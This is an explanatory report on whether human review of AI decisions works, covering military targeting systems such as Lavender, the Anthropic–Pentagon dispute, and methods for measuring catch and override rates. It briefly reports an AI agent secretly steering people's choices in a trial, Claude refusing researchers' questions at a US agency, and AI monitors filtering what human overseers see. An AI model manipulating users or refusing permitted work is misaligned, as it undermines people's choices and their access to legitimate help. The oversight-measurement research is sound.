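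The 2023 revision of the directive kept the sentence about human judgment, which was still there in May 2025. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls the sentence a centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations. In early June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. By late November there was no public sign of a new text.

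NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which includes Bloomberg's reporting, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which puts the human on the loop. It also states that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the Pentagon's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine is about the future and the department decides which decisions are critical.

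### Lavender

The best-known account of human approval in AI-assisted targeting comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on a system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender used surveillance data to rate how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and that it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the report said the check mostly consisted of confirming that the target was a man. The army had reportedly examined a sample of several hundred targets, found that about 10% were errors, and accepted that rate.

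If the error rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 of them, though the army didn't strike everyone on the list. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman mistaken for a militant, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone, two of the errors the officers described.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the conditions in international law and the military's own orders. The military's account and the officers' could both be partly true, because officers can rush an examination that the army requires. But the officers were anonymous, and the 20-second figure came from only one of them, so it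 isn't an average for the whole army.

Later reporting supports parts of the story. In December 2024 the New York Times, which had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that Israel quickly used up its pre-war list of vetted targets and turned to AI to find new ones. It also reported an order that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 but said it had obeyed the law. The 20-second and 10% figures still rest on the officers' testimony, and Israel has published no review records that could confirm or refute them.

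### How approval survives a faster pace

Five officers who each review targets for ten hours a day can spend two and a half hours on each target if analysts give them 20 a day, but only three minutes if software gives them 1,000. An officer approves every strike in both cases, so the army can truthfully say that a human is in the loop. But three minutes is too short to ask another unit what it knows or to find out whether a family has moved into the building. Automation bias also makes a hurried officer more likely to accept the software's suggestion.

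*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column reprinted in The Straits Times, describes "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, that once took hours and now take minutes or seconds. It argues that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than an obvious lack of it.

An army could avoid this effect by keeping to 20 targets a day and using the time the software saves to check each one more thoroughly. But NDTV reports that the US military, in its new doctrine, expects AI to increase the tempo of operations.

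### Anthropic and the US government

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the defence department told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

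In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI was too unreliable to power them (Amodei, 2026). He offered to help with research to improve its reliability.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the department wanted to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reports. He called the use of Anthropic's technology for "all lawful purposes" a common-sense request that would keep the company from jeopardising military operations (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

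The two sides therefore described similar intentions but disagreed about who should make the final decision. The wording mattered because current policy already allows weapons that select their own targets, and the department can rewrite that policy without asking a supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

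The courts have split over the government's two designations of Anthropic. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind the first designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law behind the second covers "any person".

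Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, regardless of Anthropic's intent. The dissenting judge read the second law as also requiring malicious intent. The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin's order describes such refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model rather than the government version. The majority also cited evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms, but Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to particular operations.

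For now, the department may exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, while Lin's injunction blocks the wider bans. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree to a rehearing.

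Neither ruling settles how much human judgment a strike needs. The restriction would also have been hard to police. Lin noted in the order that it was purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see directly how the department used Claude.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments instead gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

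Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The expert group had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, though not on its legal status.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and limits on the rest. The treaty talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. A treaty that used that definition could leave out a system like Lavender, because an officer approves its targets, however briefly.

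### When a required human decision makes sense

The case for autonomy is strongest in missile defence. An anti-ship missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers about 680 metres a second, so a crew that detects it 20 kilometres away has roughly 30 seconds. If forty drones attack at once, requiring someone to approve each shot could get the crew killed. Directive 3000.09 allows for this by exempting some supervised systems from its special review by senior officials if those systems defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack and target objects, not people.

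Attackers also have reasons to want autonomy. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can finish the attack alone still works. Speed matters too, because an army that waits for approvals may lose to one that acts without them. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, arguing that war was changing faster than the military's processes. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, although that figure includes drones that people steer.

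Autonomous weapons might save civilian lives. A machine doesn't get tired or vengeful, and it needn't shoot first to protect itself. If a weapon were shown to hit the wrong people less often than soldiers do, insisting on a human decision would lead to more innocent deaths. This argument is serious, but it depends on evidence from realistic conditions, and a weapon's performance against a known type of tank is little guide to its performance in a crowded street.

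The law of war requires more than recognising a target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) lists the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. A missile's speed and course are good evidence of what it is, but a sensor may miss or misread the facts that show whether a person is a fighter or is trying to surrender. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know whom it will strike, when or where, so they can't weigh the harm of that particular attack, and it would be harder to hold them responsible for it.

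These arguments mostly concern different targets. A ship's crew has only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, but the officers in the Lavender report described bombing many suspects at home at night, when the reviewer faced no immediate attack. The target may leave during a longer review, but that risk doesn't explain why a review should take 20 seconds. The case for requiring a human decision is strongest for planned attacks on people, provided that the human has the time and information to refuse.

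### What an army could measure

The software that presents a target could record when an officer opened the file and when he approved the target. The shortest reviews matter most, because an average would obscure the rushed cases. Some officers will have studied a target beforehand, and an accurate measure of review time would include that work.

Like other override rates, a rejection rate is informative only alongside an error rate. Suppose ten of every 100 proposed targets are wrong and officers reject one. Even if the rejected target was one of the ten, they approved nine wrong ones. To estimate the error rate, a team could use later intelligence to re-examine a random sample of approved targets, including some the army never struck. The team would need to be independent of the army, because an army that counts the dead as militants by default will find few of its own errors.

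Outsiders can't obtain any of this now. Target files contain intelligence sources, which armies have good reason to protect. The latest public version of the US targeting doctrine dates from 2018. Anews notes that public information doesn't always establish how far humans were involved in individual attacks. Even the company that supplied the model couldn't see how the Pentagon used it.

Investigations usually follow strikes that attract attention. The Pentagon announced an investigation into an attack on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. It is not publicly known whether AI played any part. Such an investigation can establish how one target was approved, but estimating how often officers approve wrong targets would require a random sample of targeting files, including those from strikes nobody complained about.

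## How to measure whether a review works

A benefits office can measure its reviews more easily than an army can, because it can work out from its own files what each claimant should have received. The manager of the imaginary office needs five rates. In this example, the values are invented and the rule now covers all 100,000 claims a year.

| Symbol | Rate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| e | Error rate: the share of the AI's proposals that are wrong | 5% |
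| c | Coverage: the share of claims that a caseworker reviews before the decision takes effect | 80% |
| h | Catch rate: the share of wrong proposals under review that the caseworker recognises as wrong | 30% |
| a | Correction rate: the chance that the right decision goes out once a caseworker has caught an error | 90% |
| f | False-override rate: the share of correct proposals under review that the caseworker changes or rejects | 1% |

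### How many errors the review removes

The review corrects a share c·h·a of the AI's errors, where c is the share of errors that reach a caseworker, h is the share of those that the caseworker catches, and a is the share of caught errors that the caseworker gets corrected. In this office that is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 21.6%. Of the AI's 5,000 errors, 4,000 reach caseworkers, who catch 1,200 and get 1,080 corrected.

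The reviewers also see 76,000 correct proposals and wrongly change 1% of them, which adds 760 new errors. The total number of errors falls from 5,000 to 4,680, a 6.4% drop. The office could truthfully announce that people review four in five claims and correct more than a thousand mistakes a year, without revealing how little the total had fallen.

Review reduces the number of errors only if e·h·a is greater than (1 − e)·f. With the office's other rates unchanged, caseworkers must catch more than 21% of the errors they see for review to reduce the total. Review can also create more errors than it corrects if the AI improves. If the AI were wrong in only 2% of cases and the caseworkers worked as before, they would correct 432 errors and create 784.

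These sums give every error the same weight. If the corrected errors averaged €400 and the new ones €50, the review would prevent €432,000 of wrong payments and cause €38,000, a much better result than you would expect from the 6.4% figure. The US government measures errors in its food benefits programme, SNAP, by value. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) explains that each state's error rate is the total overpaid or underpaid as a percentage of all benefits, ignoring small discrepancies ($56 or less in 2024).

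Coverage in c·h·a means the share of errors that people review, which can differ from the share of all claims they review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) estimates from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside those companies. If staff picked what to review at random, they would see fewer than one flaw in 10,000. But AI monitors choose most of what staff review because it looks suspicious, so staff may see a far larger share of the flaws.

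Comparing the time available for a review with the time it takes can rule out some claims about it. Suppose an office has 7,500 staff hours a year for 80,000 reviews, or 5.6 minutes each. Chohlas-Wood cites a US state where experienced caseworkers took under five minutes to check only a household's income, and about 7.5 minutes in timing exercises that covered more of the case. The office's staff could therefore check income but not much else. If they spent 7.5 minutes on each claim, they could review only 60,000, and would have to catch 40% of the errors in those claims to correct as many as before. A manager who promises a full review in 5.6 minutes should have to explain how it can be done, though having enough time doesn't prove that reviewers used it well.

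### What an override rate can prove

Caseworkers override some wrong proposals and some correct ones, so the override rate among reviewed claims is o = e·h + (1 − e)·f. In the office, this rate is 2.45%, or 1,960 overrides, of which 1,200 are justified.

The second part of the formula can't be negative, so e·h can't be greater than o, which means h ≤ o/e. If an AI system is wrong in 10% of cases and its reviewer overrides 2% of cases, the reviewer catches at most a fifth of the errors, even if every override was justified. If the reviewer also rejects 1% of the correct outputs, the reviewer catches 11% of the errors.

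This bound is useful because it can be calculated from two numbers, one of which organisations often already have. Polish job-centre counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, so if at least 5% of the profiles were wrong, they changed at most 12% of the wrong ones. There is no matching lower bound, so someone who overrides 10% of cases may have caught every error or none. The bound can also be loose. For the benefits office it is 49%, but the caseworkers catch 30%.

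The formula assumes that reviewers override every error they recognise. The caseworker who found the cleaner's duplicated wages but only added a note caught the error, but no override appeared in the log. The bound therefore doesn't limit how many errors reviewers notice but don't override. The error rate also has to come from the same cases as the override rate. If the office sends its caseworkers only the most doubtful claims, the AI's average error rate across all claims will be too low for the calculation.

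### Where the numbers come from

The office can get coverage, review time and the override rate from its logs if the software keeps the AI's original proposal. If the software overwrites the proposal with the final decision, nobody can tell what the caseworker changed. The log should also record when each decision took effect, because an approval on Monday for a payment that went out on Friday doesn't count towards coverage. To estimate a, the office can check how many of the justified objections led to the right payment.

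The office can't calculate e, h or f from logs alone, because someone first has to establish which proposals were wrong. One way to do this is blind re-decision, in which experienced staff decide a random sample of reviewed claims again from the documents, without seeing the AI's proposal or the first caseworker's decision.

A sample of 2,000 claims should contain about 100 wrong proposals, of which the caseworkers caught about 30, and 1,900 correct ones, of which they spoiled about 19. One sample therefore gives all three rates. But at an hour per claim, checking it would take 2,000 hours, more than a quarter of the time the office has for the reviews themselves.

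State auditors already do something similar for SNAP. According to Chohlas-Wood, they draw a random sample of households each month, re-examine the files, interview the participants again and collect new information. The interviews can reveal mistakes that the files don't show, such as unreported income from a job. The auditors measure how accurate payments are after all the earlier checks, so the error rate they find corresponds to the office's remaining errors, not to e.

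#### Seeded errors

When errors are rare, a random sample contains too few to measure the catch rate. If the AI were wrong in one claim in 1,000, staff would have to re-decide about 100,000 claims to find 100 errors. A seeded-error test avoids this because the office supplies the errors. The office copies real files, doubles a wage entry in one, enters the wrong date of birth in another, and mixes them into the ordinary queue with the proposals the AI would have made. The software must stop these cases before they lead to a payment. Anthropic took the same precaution when it planted dangerous commands among 1,053 testers' permission prompts.

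Suppose caseworkers catch 30 of 100 seeded errors. The 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is roughly 21% to 39%. The office's review stops reducing errors near the low end of that range, so this test would barely establish that the review helps. With 400 seeded errors and the same catch rate, the interval would be about 25% to 35%. An individual caseworker who catches six of 20 could have a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%, so the office shouldn't use these results to rank staff.

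A test with seeded errors also needs correct cases, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. Only the false overrides would reveal the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, recommends matching flawed items with flaw-free ones for such tests.

Ghanem also explains that a seeded test can mislead, because people who have read the AI's output and adopted its assumptions may miss the AI's own errors more often than planted ones. Ghanem measures this by dividing the miss rate on the AI's own errors by the miss rate on planted errors. A ratio of 1 means that the seeded test is a fair guide. If caseworkers miss 70% of planted errors but 85% of the AI's own, the ratio is 1.2. Even this ratio means that the true catch rate is 15%, half the 30% measured in the seeded test. The office's review would then correct 540 errors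 and create 760. To find the ratio, the office still has to re-decide some real cases, so a seeded test can't entirely replace the random sample.

#### Comparing claims with and without review

The most direct way to test a review is to leave some claims out of it. The office already reviews only 80% of its claims. If it chose the other 20% at random, it could compare the final error rates of the two groups. It would expect 5% of the unreviewed decisions to be wrong and 4.6% of the reviewed ones. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference this small, the office would need about 45,000 claims in each of two equal groups, and staff would have to re-decide them all.

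Staff can find the net effect with less work by re-deciding only the 1,960 claims that caseworkers overrode, or a random sample of them, because approving a proposal changes nothing. If they re-decided all 1,960, they would find that caseworkers had changed 1,080 decisions from wrong to right and 760 from right to wrong. They could not calculate the review's catch rate this way, because they would not find the errors that caseworkers had approved.

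A randomised comparison is more useful when the review affects other people's work. The engineers who maintain the AI may test it less carefully if they expect caseworkers to find its mistakes, and sampling overrides would not reveal that. A randomised comparison is also useful when a person and an AI reach a decision together and nobody records what the AI alone would have done. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour 86% of the time. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often people would have chosen the same option without the agent's influence.

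The office could also use random assignment to test whether it helps to have caseworkers record their own total before they see the AI's. Ghanem proposes a similar experiment.

### Skill and readiness to reject

One caseworker can have a higher catch rate than another because she is better at spotting errors or because she rejects more AI decisions, right or wrong. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations.

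The theory assumes that each file makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Wrong proposals look more suspicious on average, but some look fine, and some correct ones look odd. The reviewer objects when her suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), as the distance between the average suspicion for wrong proposals and the average for correct ones, measured in standard deviations.

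Both can be calculated from h and f. A table of the normal curve converts each rate into a z-score, the point on the curve below which that share of cases lies. Then d′ = z(h) − z(f), and the criterion is −½[z(h) + z(f)]. For the office's caseworkers, z(0.30) is −0.52 and z(0.01) is −2.33, so d′ is 1.8 and the criterion is 1.4. Here are three imaginary caseworkers who each review 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong:

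| Caseworker | Errors caught | Correct proposals rejected | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 15 (30%) | about 10 (1%) | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Priya | 35 (70%) | 95 (10%) | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Lena | 35 (70%) | about 10 (1%) | 2.9 | 0.9 |

Priya is no better than Tom at telling correct proposals from wrong ones. She catches more errors because she needs less evidence before she objects, so a manager who looked only at errors caught would mistakenly think she was as good as Lena and much better than Tom. Tom could match her catch rate just by becoming more suspicious, but he would then reject about as many correct proposals as she does. He would need better information, more time or more skill to match Lena.

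Overall accuracy can hide the same difference. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual measures, accuracy and how often people agree with an AI, don't show whether the AI has changed how much evidence people require. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to AI models that check other AI systems, and similarly notes that an overseer's accuracy can change because it has become better at telling flawed work from sound work or because it has become more suspicious.

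The best threshold depends on how often the AI is wrong. With 50 errors in 1,000 claims, Priya leaves more errors than she started with, while Tom slightly reduces them. With 300 errors in 1,000, she would reduce the total by about 119 and he by 74. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of people who receive AI advice. They should accept more of it when the AI is more accurate than they are, but accepting more can hurt when they are more accurate. The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed error leaves a family without money and a false override causes a day's delay, Priya's threshold may be the right one even when the AI's error rate is 5%.

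Papers differ on the sign of the criterion, so anyone comparing published results should check it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a negative criterion means that the overseer is more inclined to reject, as in the table above, but in *Beyond AI advice* it means that people are more inclined to accept. Small tests also give unstable values of d′. Tom would make about one false override in 100 correct cases, and if he made none, his d′ would be infinite.

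### What researchers propose to measure

Inspectors could accept much less than this. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) maps the Act's requirements to methods for checking them. For human oversight, the methods include confirming that an operator can take control at any time, assessing whether operators can supervise and intervene, and checking that the organisation has documented its oversight. The benefits office could pass all of these checks whether its catch rate was 30% or 3%.

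In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect inspections to fall somewhere between such checklists and tests of whether overseers actually detect and override errors. Checklists need few resources, but an inspector who uses them risks assuming that the oversight works. Tests need people trained in experimental methods, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat tests, since a new version of the AI or a change of staff could invalidate an old result. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest, as one compromise, adding a test when the checklist result is unclear. But the benefits office's checklist result would be clear and would not prompt a test, so a regulator would do better to test a few randomly chosen organisations as well.

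Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for reviewers who can't exercise independent judgment in practice. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (2026), they propose tracking the average review time, the share of seeded errors that reviewers detect, and how often reviewers override or escalate safety-critical recommendations. Ghanem's longer list includes the catch rate on seeded errors when reviewers work without AI help, the share of decisions for which reviewers recorded a judgment before seeing the AI's, and the time it takes to halt the system in a drill. Ghanem also compares the override rate with the AI's measured error rate, and concludes that someone who never overrides a system known to make errors "is not reviewing", even if the process document says otherwise.

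*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests a method that takes less work for companies that use AI in their own research. They would record, for random subsets of the AI's outputs, whether a person reviewed each one, what defects it had, how severe they were, and whether someone found them during the review, afterwards, or only once the output was in use. They could then estimate a catch rate from their ordinary records. That estimate would be too high because it leaves out defects nobody has found yet. If reviewers found 40 defects and users later found 20, the apparent catch rate is 67%, but if another 60 remain hidden, the true rate is 33%.

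Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. For decisions reserved for people, such as whether to release a model, they want companies to separately report how often the responsible staff override deliberately flawed proposals. Similar tests exist outside AI. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray images, and American clinical laboratories have to process samples whose true results they don't know. But Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what AI companies' monitors flag. Anthropic has written that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of this human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

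*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the AI data company Scale AI, measures how well the whole system works by combining the AI's accuracy on the cases it handles alone with the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Suppose an AI handles 70% of cases alone and gets 80% of those right, and the organisation wants 76% of all cases to be right. The unreviewed cases contribute 56 percentage points, so reviewers must get at least two-thirds of the remaining cases right to contribute the other 20. The framework reports this minimum, which an organisation can compare with its reviewers' actual success rate. It also requires a margin for statistical uncertainty, so the real minimum would be somewhat higher.

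In a case study by Chatrath and colleagues, two AI models answered questions about hospital patients' records with almost the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second only 29.6%. The system sent people the cases in which the AI reported low confidence, which works better when an AI's confidence is a good guide to its errors. The review percentages depend on an assumed success rate for reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues warn that this rate may vary with the cases reviewers receive, which may be harder than average.

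Chohlas-Wood's simulation of SNAP reviews relies on the same kind of assumptions. It assumes that reviewers who search part of a case have a 50% chance of correcting its errors, and that those who check a specific problem flagged by an AI have an 80% chance. Chohlas-Wood varied these figures and reached similar conclusions, but a state could still replace the assumed figures with its own measurements before spending money based on the simulation.

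A success rate for reviewed cases also needs a baseline. In the benefits office, 95% of the AI's proposals were right before review and 95.4% of decisions were right after it, so review raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

### Where the measurements go wrong

All these rates can be measured only if someone can establish the right answer. That is easy for the cleaner's income but may be impossible for a discretionary hardship payment. Suppose two experienced caseworkers decide the same applications separately and disagree on 15% of them. An AI that decided like a typical caseworker would then seem wrong about 15% of the time when compared with any one caseworker, and a reviewer who approved its proposals would seem to miss errors that are really differences of judgment. Langer and colleagues add that several definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once, so an override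 can be right under one and wrong under another.

The office can still measure part of such decisions. It can seed factual mistakes, such as a missing medical letter, and see whether caseworkers notice. It can also report how often two people agree when they decide the same case separately, which shows how precise an error rate could be. It shouldn't publish a catch rate for the rest.

Pistillo and colleagues think that seeded tests probably overstate how much reviewers detect, because reviewers may behave differently if they suspect a test. An announced test week would be the worst design. The office could instead spread 100 seeded errors over the year's 80,000 reviews, one in every 800, and tell its staff that they exist but not where they are. Realistic testing is harder when real errors are very rare. If the AI were wrong once in 10,000 claims, the same reviews would contain eight real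 errors. Adding 100 seeded ones would make errors more than 13 times as common, so the test would measure how reviewers perform when they find errors fairly often. Ghanem would count that as a benefit, since regular seeded errors help to keep reviewers alert, but the measured catch rate would apply only while the office kept seeding.

The override rate is the easiest of these numbers to manipulate. Suppose the manager learns that the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and tells caseworkers to override 5%. They now override 2.45%, so they need about 2,040 more overrides. If they can't identify any more errors and pick claims at random from those they would have approved, about 73 of the extra overrides will be justified and 1,967 will replace a correct decision with a wrong one. The total number of errors rises to nearly 6,600, compared with the 5,000 the AI would have made without review. The override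 rate would still match the error rate, so Ghanem's comparison alone would not reveal the problem.

Laux and Ruschemeier think the AI Act's provision on automation bias could lead providers to design systems that push overseers to correct too much rather than too little. They note that too much correction may suit the purpose of oversight better, since oversight aims to reduce the risks from AI. That is reasonable when a false override only delays a decision, but not when it takes money from someone who was entitled to it. An organisation that rewards overrides should therefore re-decide a sample of them.

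Error counts also leave out the other purposes of a review, such as dignity and responsibility. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) argues that people find it hard to accept an opaque decision as legitimate even when it is correct. The office can measure part of this by counting how many claimants spoke to someone before a cut took effect, how many received reasons they could understand, and how often the person they spoke to had the authority to change the decision.

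## How to compare a stated principle with deployed practice

An office can know its catch rate without knowing whether its reviews match what it promised, what the law requires or what the public wants. Subtracting one percentage from another measures that gap only if both percentages count the same thing. Seven in ten people in EY's survey called human oversight essential. If people reviewed 30% of AI decisions, the 40-point difference would have no meaning, because the first figure counts people and the second counts decisions.

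Suppose 70% of people want a person to review every loan refusal, and lenders review 70% of refusals. The difference between the two percentages is zero, yet 30% of refusals go out without the review that most people want. The difference can also change because the mix of decisions changes. If a platform reviews half of its million yearly decisions and then starts to delete a million spam messages a year automatically, the share it reviews falls to 25%, even though it treats all other posts as before.

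Three other comparisons avoid this problem. Each measures how often practice meets a standard taken from a promise, a law or a survey.

### An organisation's promise against its own records

Comparing a stated principle with practice requires the dated text of the principle, a list of the decisions it covers, and a log of when a person reviewed each decision and when the decision took effect. The organisation using the AI holds the list and the log. Its AI supplier's records are a poor substitute because a supplier such as Anthropic can't see reviews done in its customers' own software.

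Outsiders can usually judge a company only by what it publishes. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used 30 indicators to score companies on this material. It also acknowledges that a company may have kept its commitments without publishing evidence, since most of the commitments didn't require publication. A low score therefore shows poor disclosure, but not necessarily a broken commitment.

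Ranking offices by broken promises favours those that make vague ones. An office that promises to review every refusal and reviews 95% of them has broken its promise, but nobody can show that an office reviewing 10% has broken a promise of "appropriate human oversight". The comparison therefore has to report how strict each promise is and list the untestable ones separately.

An organisation may also not know about all the AI it uses. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city documented a record number of tools in March 2026, which could mean that agencies used more tools or reported more of them. Decisions made with an unreported tool would be missing from the comparison.

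A complete log can still exaggerate a person's influence on a decision. Suppose an AI reduces 500 job applications to a shortlist of five, and a recruiter reads all five. The log could show that she reviewed every application she received, although nobody read the other 495. Tony Bader, a technology executive, writes in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that a signature identifies who was accountable for a decision but not who shaped it. He wants companies to record what the AI ranked, filtered or set as the default.

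### A legal duty against a random sample of those it binds

A regulator would need a list of the organisations that a law binds, a random sample from it, and the power to inspect their records. The list is often missing. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem in New York City's hiring law, under which employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the researchers put together their own list of employers. That list is useful, but it isn't a random sample of employers that must disclose.

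An inspector could instead start from all employers above a certain size, find out which ones use a covered tool, and then check whether those comply. Suppose she samples 400 employers and finds that 120 use such a tool and 30 of those comply. The compliance rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 33%. If she had only looked for disclosures on all 400 websites, she would have found them on 7.5%, and she could not have interpreted that figure without knowing how many of the employers used a covered tool.

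The inspector would have to apply the law's definition herself, because employers have reasons to say their tools fall outside it. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more, so an employer may prefer not to commission an audit that could be used as evidence against it. Refusals to cooperate would also make employers look better than they are if those with something to hide refuse more often. The inspector also has to decide whether to count employers or applicants, since one large company may screen more people than a hundred small ones.

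### Public preference against practice in the same kind of decision

The survey question and the practice figure have to describe the same arrangement. If pollsters ask whether AI should make the final decision on a loan without supervision, their results should be compared with lenders' records of how many loan decisions were made that way. Content moderation is an easier place to start because the EU's public database already covers it. Pollsters could ask about "fully automated" removals, although platforms apply that label inconsistently.

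Even with matching subjects, the survey counts people and the records count decisions, so the two figures can appear side by side but shouldn't be subtracted. A better method is to ask loan applicants what they want and, with their permission, look up what they got. Suppose that of 1,000 applicants, 700 want a person to decide and 400 get one, but only 250 are in both groups. Both figures now count applicants, so subtracting them is valid and gives a gap of 30 percentage points. But 450 applicants, or 45%, wanted a person and didn't get one. Subtraction gives a smaller figure because it offsets them against the 150 applicants who got a person they hadn't asked for.

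Researchers should ask applicants whether they want human review before they learn the outcome, because someone who has just been refused a loan may want it only because of the refusal. Applicants who allow access to their records may also differ from those who don't. A gap in this comparison isn't evidence of wrongdoing, since a lender may never have promised what its applicants want.

### The denominator decides the answer

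Suppose a firm makes 1,000,000 decisions a year with AI and considers 10,000 of them high-stakes. It promises to review all 10,000 but reviews 9,000 of them and no other decisions.

| Which decisions count | Number | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| Those the firm calls high-stakes | 10,000 | 90% |
| Those an outside expert would call high-stakes, including all of the firm's | 50,000 | 18% |
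| The firm's high-stakes decisions after it relabels the 1,000 unreviewed ones as routine | 9,000 | 100% |

The first two rows are both accurate, so a critic could publish the first and the firm could publish the second. The 90% measures how closely the firm kept its promise, and the 0.9% measures how much of the AI's work anyone checks. Neither shows whether the firm promised enough, which depends on what the other 990,000 decisions were. If they were spam filtering, 0.9% may be fine. The last row is the most worrying because the firm reaches 100% without reviewing any more decisions.

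For software agents, the measured coverage of human oversight also depends on the unit chosen. An agent that issues a refund might make ten tool calls to read the customer's file, one to send the money and one to send an email. If a person approves only the payment, coverage is 8% of tool calls but 100% of refunds.

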